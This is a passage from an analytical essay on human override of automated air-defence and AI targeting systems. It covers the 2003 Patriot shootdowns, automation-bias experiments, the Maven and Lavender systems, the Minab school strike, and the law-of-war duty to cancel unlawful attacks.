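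The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). That is three times as long as the captain's countdown in the earlier example. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

But the crew had little reason to doubt the symbol. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending jet met those criteria. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery couldn't try it because nobody had loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters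 only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

The battery's mode isn't entirely clear. Hawley traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, while the ministry writes that the crew launched the missile. The ministry also calls the battery "autonomous", but it means that the crew were working largely cut off from headquarters.

US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry listed the rules themselves among the causes, along with training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The two findings are compatible because the crew followed their Army training, which had not taught them to recognise false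 alarms.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this was a false track created by radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Near its destination, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, detected no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

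Central Command described a more deliberate decision. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it found that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. They grew "increasingly confident" as they heard each other's reports, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. In this account people made a bad decision, while in Hawley's they didn't realise they had made one. Either way, asking a second battery did not help, because its crew made the same mistake.

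The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a product of hindsight. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but during the war Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also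 judged that eight of the nine missile engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, so trusting the system had benefits too.

The Air Force reacted faster and went further. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to ask, and Hawley thinks the order took Patriot "out of the fight". No more missiles came, which Hawley calls lucky. The order was a response to too much trust in the machine, but it might have stopped crews from using it when they needed it.

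The Army later added oversight to the chain of decisions and taught trainees to question the system's labels, using cases like those of 2003. But it did not make training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for every way it could fail.

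The 2003 shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about putting people in charge of watching automated air defences. A general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto" fully automated. Such a crew's power to veto the system is only nominal. Better training alone might not have saved the Tornado, though, because codes and communications were also missing.

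### When the crew got it wrong

In July 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own judgment. "Identified" may overstate what the software did, but the crew did have largely correct data. The Navy's inquiry found that the data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards the ship.

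The ship's crew already had full control in 1988, so giving them more power over the machine would not have saved the airliner. They needed to pay more attention to the ship's data. An instruction to trust the machine less might have made things worse for them, though it would have helped the Patriot crews in 2003, who needed to be more sceptical of their system's output.

In a more recent case, both the equipment and the people failed. In December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

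TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification system was not working, and the sailors on watch didn't know it. The ship's data link with other ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. The ship had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. People called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored or didn't hear them. The investigators held the captain responsible because, despite the faults, the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify shooting. Task & Purpose adds that, according to the investigation, physical and psychological factors may have impaired the crew's understanding of events.

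### Experiments on following machine advice

Accidents do not show how often people accept bad advice, because investigators rarely study cases where someone stopped a mistake. But experiments can compare many people facing the same choice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had either 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

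People switched their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How often they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn's model predicts that people with the least AI background switch 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate amount 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. They take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who had done well in the practice rounds also relied less on the AI.

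But someone who switches may not be biased, because the advice may be right. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds correct, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. It makes sense for people who can barely do a task to follow an adviser that has passed extensive tests. The study is therefore better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often people rely on it when they shouldn't.

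Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to make simulated drone strikes. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall, with no time limit, whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

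| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their answer in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed text. They were more likely to change it if they had been unsure of their first answer, and less likely if they had first seen civilians.

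Part of the gap between these reversal rates and the much lower 23 per cent in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study comes from how reversals were counted. Holbrook and colleagues count only disagreements, while Horowitz and Kahn's figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed. Random advice on a two-way choice agrees about half the time, so if hardly anyone switched after agreement, people in the nine-country study switched in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements, which is much closer to Holbrook and colleagues' rates.

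Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust. The term fits the result, since people made their own decisions worse by listening to the robot. It is less clear that they were unreasonable, because nobody told them how accurate the robot was or whether their earlier answers had been right. They could have suspected the robot was unreliable from how often it disagreed with them. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should disagree with a perfect adviser in three or four trials out of twelve, and this robot disagreed in about six. Few people would notice that, and an operator whose strikes are hard to check afterwards might not either.

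### West Point cadets

Neither experiment used soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against a guide.

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds analysed, including those in which the AI was right, and members of the public did so in 9.0 per cent. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a model to estimate the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

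Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. The gap could also arise because cadets did better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right against 52 per cent for the public, or because they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. It remains after the researchers adjust for practice scores, age, sex and AI background, so it is probably real. It could still reflect who gets into West Point rather than what they learn there. A survey taken for a little course credit is also weak evidence of how a tired crew would act when it believes a missile is coming.

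All three studies showed people one case at a time, without the queue of proposals that builds up in a large attack. They tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether people miss a danger that the machine failed to report. None used a current AI model, whose fluent explanations might persuade more people or give them more to check.

### Rejecting good advice

The same paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias. They also suggest that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them accept good advice.

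The number of rounds casts doubt on this. The paper says it counts only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine versions of the test involved AI, which gives about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, but the paper counts 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, and the paper counts 1,592. The totals therefore appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who were already right and had nothing to change. The gap in following wrong advice is more reliable, because people rarely switch after an adviser agrees with them.

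Other evidence of aversion is weaker. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly. But people can be poor judges of what influenced them, and someone who distrusts a computer's ethics may still trust it to recognise a missile.

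Governments have paid more attention to automation bias than to aversion to AI. The Political Declaration on military AI asks states to train personnel to mitigate automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that aversion can do as much harm, and that reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

### Training, confidence and delay

Better training probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. If that holds for weapons, crews will check a consistently accurate system less, and its rare mistakes will be harder to catch. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult cases instead of doing rote drills. Exercises could include convincing false tracks, so that crews see the system fail before they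 use it in combat.

Telling people how far to trust a system also has some effect. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Among the young members of the public, the rate barely differed. The paper's text and tables give different overall switching rates for cadets, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The result also concerns a system's general record, whereas a display that reads "hostile, 94 per cent" gives the captain a figure for one track. That figure helps only if about 94 in 100 tracks with the same figure are hostile.

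Of these remedies, forcing people to pause has been tested least for decisions to use force. Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues where such measures reduced overtrust in AI advice on healthy meals. But participants in Holbrook's own study had no time limit and committed to an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. A pause may do little if the operator has nothing new to examine.

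The Patriot cases support the same conclusion. A short wait would probably have saved the Tornado, because the radar was about to provide new information. Putting the launchers on standby also forced a pause, but it failed because the order that ended the pause also let the system fire. A designer could separate the two steps, so that readying a launcher never authorises a shot. Kahn and colleagues cite research that supports prompting people to verify an output independently. For the captain, this might be an on-screen prompt to check with air traffic control, if she has time to call.

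### What a mistaken override costs

An operator who stops more wrong attacks will usually stop some correct ones too. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong. The operator stops half of the wrong ones, but also mistakenly stops 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones. She prevents 10 wrong attacks and blocks 49 correct ones. Her overrides do more good than harm only if carrying out a wrong attack does more than 4.9 times as much harm as blocking a correct one.

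A drone that can break off and try again should pass that test easily. A ship under missile attack may not, because failing to stop one missile could kill more people than firing at one wrong target.

If *p* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong proposals the operator stops, and *f* the share of right ones the operator blocks, the break-even ratio is *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ *hp*. Small changes in these rates can change the ratio a great deal.

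| Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones blocked | A wrong engagement must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 4.9 missed ones |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 2.45 missed ones |
| 20 | 50% | 1% | 0.98 missed ones |
| 5 | 50% | 5% | 19.9 missed ones |

Reducing an operator's mistaken stops from 5 to 1 per cent helps more than having her catch every wrong proposal. If the software improves while the operator does not, her override becomes harder to justify. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven ballistic-missile engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. At that rate, an operator with the same skill would be worth having even if a missed missile were twice as bad as a wrong shot, though eleven engagements are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

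The calculation does not show whether any real override passes or fails, because its rates are invented and none of the studies above measures them for a weapon in service. It also assumes that errors are independent. If the software mislabels every medical flight in the same way, an operator who spots the first mistake can prevent the later ones. Finally, it treats killing the wrong people as a loss that a large enough gain could outweigh, whereas the law of war forbids some attacks whatever the military gain.

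The example suggests why operators might stop using an override that is worth having. Of the 59 shots she stops, 49 would have been correct, so about five in six of her interventions are mistakes. A commander looking only at that record would tell her to trust the system more, even where a wrong engagement is ten times as bad as a missed one.

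## What does an override mean when AI only recommends targets or plans?

The captain's battery fires at a hostile track unless she stops it. Much of the AI in military headquarters works under consent control instead. A decision-support system proposes targets, weapons or plans, and nothing happens until an officer approves. The officer can formally override any output by refusing or ignoring it, but other people's earlier choices determine much of what the officer gets to approve.

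### From sensor data to a ranked list

Take a major at an air headquarters in an invented war, whose job is to approve strikes on mobile missile launchers. Satellites and drones send in more pictures than his analysts could ever look at. The software turns them into proposals in five steps:

1. Image-recognition models find objects in the pictures and label them, for example "launcher, 91 per cent".
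2. The software combines these detections with radar data, intercepted signals and written reports, and matches the ones that concern the same vehicle.
3. It compares each vehicle with the commander's priorities and with a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals, then ranks the vehicles that remain.
4. It pairs each target with aircraft and weapons that could reach it.
5. It may combine several strikes into a course of action, with timings and routes.

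Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train them on large amounts of data. An officer using an older system could in principle read the rule that classified a truck as a launcher. A trained model gives the officer a score, and he has to decide how far to trust it.

The person reviewing the AI's recommendation can reject a label, remove a target, ask for a different aircraft or send back the whole plan. The reviewer doesn't need a radio link to a missile in flight and doesn't have to act before a countdown ends.

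### What the major cannot refuse

The major can reject only the targets that the software lists. Suppose satellites have photographed 10,000 vehicles, of which 200 are launchers. The software scores each vehicle and lists those above a threshold that someone else set before the campaign. Raising any such threshold tends to put fewer other vehicles on the list by mistake, but it also tends to leave off more launchers.

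| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles on the major's list | 150 | 400 |
| Launchers among them | 135 | 180 |
| Other vehicles among them | 15 | 220 |
| Launchers he never sees | 65 | 20 |
| Other vehicles left after he refuses half of them | 7 or 8 | 110 |

If the major catches half the wrong vehicles under the strict threshold, he would have to catch about 97 per cent of the wrong vehicles under the loose one to do as well. Whoever chose the threshold may therefore have more influence over who gets bombed than the officer who approves the strikes. But the strict threshold also hides 65 launchers that might fire at a city tonight, so the major can't approve strikes on them.

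Refusing a recommendation gives an officer much less power than changing the settings behind it. If the software keeps labeling milk tankers as launchers, an officer can refuse each recommendation, but the same error will keep appearing on his screen and on those of officers who haven't seen the earlier mistakes. To stop it, he needs the authority to suspend that label or a quick way to reach someone who has it. Armed forces have good reason to restrict who can change settings, since one change alters hundreds of proposals at once, but less reason to deny the approving officer a way to request a change.

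The choice of options on the screen matters too. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay on human control in warfare, argues that a system that controls the number and variety of options can steer people towards choices they might not have made independently, often without their noticing. If the major's software ranks weapons by speed and displays only the top three, he may never learn that the fourth, a smaller bomb, would have spared the house next door.

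The same essay warns that oversight may be illusory when a person relies on the same inputs as the machine. Suppose the software mislabels one building in 20. If a checker with separate information misses one in ten of those mistakes, one building in 200 stays mislabeled. But if the mistakes come from an old database that the checker also consults, the rate stays close to one in 20, however carefully the checker works.

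The major also doesn't control how fast proposals arrive. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish time pressure that comes with a task from pressure that commanders create. Nuclear missiles typically take less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, whatever software the defenders use. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give people more time even there, because they might use the minutes it saves to check whether the warning was real. A headquarters planning next week's air strikes may be short of time only because its commanders want more targets.

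### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes its functions using official demonstrations, named officials and unpublished documents from Palantir, the main contractor. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed the system from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target. A user selects it, compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that for this process people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

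The figures for Maven's size and speed are less solid. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000. CSIS credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. That figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since planners can prepare a first day's list well in advance.

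CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers speed and staffing rather than how often the decisions were right. Public accuracy figures are rare, but Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Maven has probably improved a good deal since then. The figures also don't separate false labels from missed objects. This matters for an override because an officer can reject the label when the software calls a tractor a tank, but has nothing to reject when it misses a tank.

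The US military used Maven in real strikes before the war with Iran. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said it had helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria, where US forces had just struck more than 85. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, calls this the first such public statement by the US military about individual strikes.

### Lavender and related Israeli systems

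The evidence about Israel's systems is weaker because the central claims come from anonymous insiders. In 2023 and 2024, *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* described three systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposed buildings to bomb. Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy alerted the military when marked people entered their homes.

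The military disputed this account in April 2024. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

As Amoroso and colleagues summarise the reports, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and a team of specialists approved or rejected each proposed target. One source said "it really is like a factory" and that superiors judged the team by how many targets it generated. Another said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, and described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The reports put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent.

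If those figures are right, the review could hardly have worked. A list of 1,000 names would contain about 100 errors. Checking that each target was male would catch any women listed by mistake, but miss every man whom the software had wrongly linked to a militant group. Even 20 minutes per target would not help if analysts were told only to check the target's sex.

Commanders could also have eased the time pressure. Spending half an hour on each of 100 targets would take 50 hours, which seven analysts could cover in one eight-hour shift. However, the figure of 100 targets a day is for Habsora, and Lavender may have produced names much faster.

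Amoroso and colleagues treat the 10 per cent error rate as known. That seems too strong, because outsiders have no records they can use to check either that rate or the 20 seconds. Still, the accounts describe a plausible way for consent control to fail, in which an officer has full authority to refuse but neither the time nor the encouragement to do so.

### The Iran campaign and the Minab school

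*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Reports differ on what Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) also describes the model as only part of a larger system. The narrower description seems safer, since "suggested" could mean anything from finding a new building to sorting a list that people drew up years ago.

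On the first morning, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school shared a walled compound with a Revolutionary Guard base, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The building had belonged to the base until the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago.

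A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who develop targets did not know. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. In effect, the analyst overrode the building's label in one system, but the old label remained in the target database.

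Others had later chances to catch the mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites military experts who said reviewers would normally have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether they did, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If commanders did order it, the people who vetted the site also missed the school.

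The evidence that a US missile hit the school is strong. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault. A UN fact-finding mission later said a US airstrike had hit the building with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in late June, "I don't think it was us." The claim about outdated data is also fairly well supported, since US officials have described the problem to several outlets, though anonymously.

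AI's part in the strike is still unresolved. US officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. Central Command received the findings in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October. That month David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have acted on a machine's recommendation.

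An old database entry could have led to the strike with or without AI. Semafor reported that the United States had compiled its list of Iranian targets over decades. Maven might have made the strike more likely by ranking an old entry highly, or by helping people go through the list too quickly to question it. The public evidence so far is not enough to blame Maven for the strike or to clear it.

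Congress took up the wider problem at a hearing on 16 September. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems and the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions among the concerns. The five witnesses included Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment. Oliverio reported their warning that human approval may not be enough, which fits what people have said about both Gaza and Minab. But nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was on the witness list, so the hearing was more useful for arguing for new rules than for learning what Maven had done.

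### When one approval covers dozens of choices

With language models, the major may be approving a whole plan rather than a single target. CSIS describes Palantir tools that let Maven's users analyse documents, set up assistants with access to an organisation's information, and build new functions without writing code. In a scenario Palantir staged in 2023 to show planned features, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield in ordinary language, receives proposed courses of action and uses the same interface to carry the plan forward. In March 2026 the company described an example in which an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended possible next steps.

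An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using other software. Suppose the major asks one for a plan to stop a supply convoy before dawn. The agent searches the reports, drops some as unreliable, merges several sightings, picks the most likely road and estimates when the convoy will reach a bridge. It then selects two aircraft, their bombs and a refueling tanker. The major receives the plan as one page with an "approve" button.

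Perhaps 30 choices went into that page. If each has a 99 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is only 74 per cent. Many of the errors wouldn't matter, but one might be the decision to leave out a report that refugees were using the same road.

If the major refuses the plan, he also throws away 29 sound choices, and the next version may leave out the same report. He can easily ask for different aircraft because the page lists them, but he can't restore the missing report unless he knows that the agent dropped it.

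An agent's conclusions can also be harder to check than a label. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, says that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. The major can see from a photograph that a "launcher" is a milk tanker, but he can't tell from any photograph whether the convoy's commander plans to turn north. He may also trust a fluent paragraph about the commander's plans more than he should.

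Public accounts of Maven don't show how many steps US forces let an agent take before a person looks at the result. Because of how agents work, one approval could cover many choices the person never saw, but no strike is publicly known to have gone wrong this way.

### What might make refusal meaningful

Minab is the best argument for giving reviewers information that doesn't come from the target database. Google Earth shows an outdoor play area at the site as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some targeting experts hope that connecting digital systems and adding more AI would reduce errors. An automatic comparison with public maps could flag conflicts with the target database for a person to review.

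The military has already moved in this direction. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a secondhand account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The system can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source intelligence.

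It's hard to know how well these changes will work. One case seen in hindsight doesn't show how many false alarms a map comparison would raise, and reviewers who get hundreds may start to dismiss them all. Maven also can't correct the official databases by itself. If a reviewer marks a school in Maven and nobody updates the database, the old label stays there for the next planner, as it did after 2019.

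Independent staff could also help. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office the Pentagon had created at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, says the cut stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists. He told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. Bryant is knowledgeable but not neutral, and nobody can say whether the office would have gotten to the Minab school in its updates before the war.

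Another proposal is to log the reasons for each target, including the data and model version behind the label, the threshold in force and the officer's grounds for approving it. This should make failures easier to investigate. The failures at Minab went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to Egypt Independent. The case that logs prevent mistakes is weaker. The analyst's 2019 note was a logged reason, but it failed because it never reached the people who needed it.

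A display of the most relevant facts might help a reviewer more than a full log. The imagery behind the Minab target was seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. If every target showed the age of its newest image, a reviewer who saw that the image was old would have a clear reason to ask for a newer one. A language model's written explanation is less useful because the reviewer has to check it too, and it may not describe how the system arrived at the recommendation.

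Commanders could also limit the pace, for example with a minimum review time or a cap on how many proposals each reviewer handles. The +972 accounts support this, since they describe reviewers who were under pressure for output and checked almost nothing. But the drone-strike experiments suggested that extra time may do little for reviewers who have nothing new to examine. At Minab, the review would have taken a day or two if it followed normal practice, and it did not save the school. A cap would also let some mobile launchers escape.

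A cheaper option would be for commanders to stop judging reviewers by the number of targets they approve and credit them for the errors they find. Amoroso and colleagues recommend dividing responsibility clearly within the chain of command and training against automation bias, ideally under a multilateral treaty and otherwise through national doctrine and military manuals.

A commander could require an AI agent to get approval at set stages. The major might first confirm which reports the agent used and which it dropped, then the identity of the convoy, and only then the weapons and timing. This would give him three decisions he could examine, and if he rejected the identity, the agent would not proceed to weapons and timing. But a tired officer can click through three screens as easily as one. The stages also have to be separate in practice, unlike in the Patriot battery whose crew meant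 only to ready a launcher but fired it.

No one seems to have publicly tested staged approval for military agents. Target vetting is the nearest existing practice, but commanders may skip it. The Pentagon could require it for buildings and allow a faster procedure for mobile launchers. The extra check would rarely cause the military to miss its chance to strike, because a building will usually still be there the next day.

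## What does the law of war require of an override?

No general treaty on the law of war mentions an override. The nearest rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armies to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Lawyers disagree about whether an army can meet that duty with a weapon that nobody can stop.

### The rules in plain words

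Four rules matter most here:

- *Distinction*: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. They may not aim at civilians, or at soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.
- *Proportionality*: an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- *Precautions in attack*: attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and call off an attack that proves unlawful.
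- *Weapons review*: before adopting a new weapon, a state must determine whether the law would forbid its use.

"Feasible" means practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may consider the risk that an enemy will trace a drone's radio signal, but must also consider the people the drone might kill.

These rules bind people. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) argues that machines may carry out technical tasks, but humans must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgment. The *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon's legal guide for its forces, also treats the rules on attacks as obligations on people, not weapons. The two sides therefore agree that the captain and her commanders must obey the law, but disagree about whether this requires a way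 to stop the weapon.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

Under Article 57(2)(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not parties. The ICRC lists the duty as Rule 19 in its 2005 study of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. In 2006 the US government criticised the study for basing some rules on too little evidence of what states do, though it did not single out Rule 19.

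The treaty applies the words "everything feasible" to the duty to check targets but not to the duty to cancel an attack, whereas Rule 19 requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend one. Suppose a commander learns that a drone is heading for a school bus and cannot recall it. Read literally, the treaty makes this a violation, while under Rule 19 the commander has broken the law only if they failed to take a feasible step to stop the attack.

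When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC also describes the duty as doing everything feasible, so the strict reading probably has few defenders.

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "in offence or in defence", so the captain's air-defence shots count as attacks. But a separate paragraph of Article 57 calls for "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and it is debatable how much of the article's detailed list of precautions governs a missile fired at an aircraft. That uncertainty is unlikely to excuse a captain who ignores a warning about an ambulance plane, since stopping the shot would also be a reasonable precaution.

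### Can anyone meet the duty with a weapon that nobody can stop?

The argument against such weapons is that people must stop an attack once they learn it is unlawful, so anyone who launches a weapon that nobody can stop has given up on that duty in advance. The ICRC supports part of this argument, saying that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own because the duty to cancel continues afterwards. Attackers must also keep collecting information during the attack, as far as feasible.

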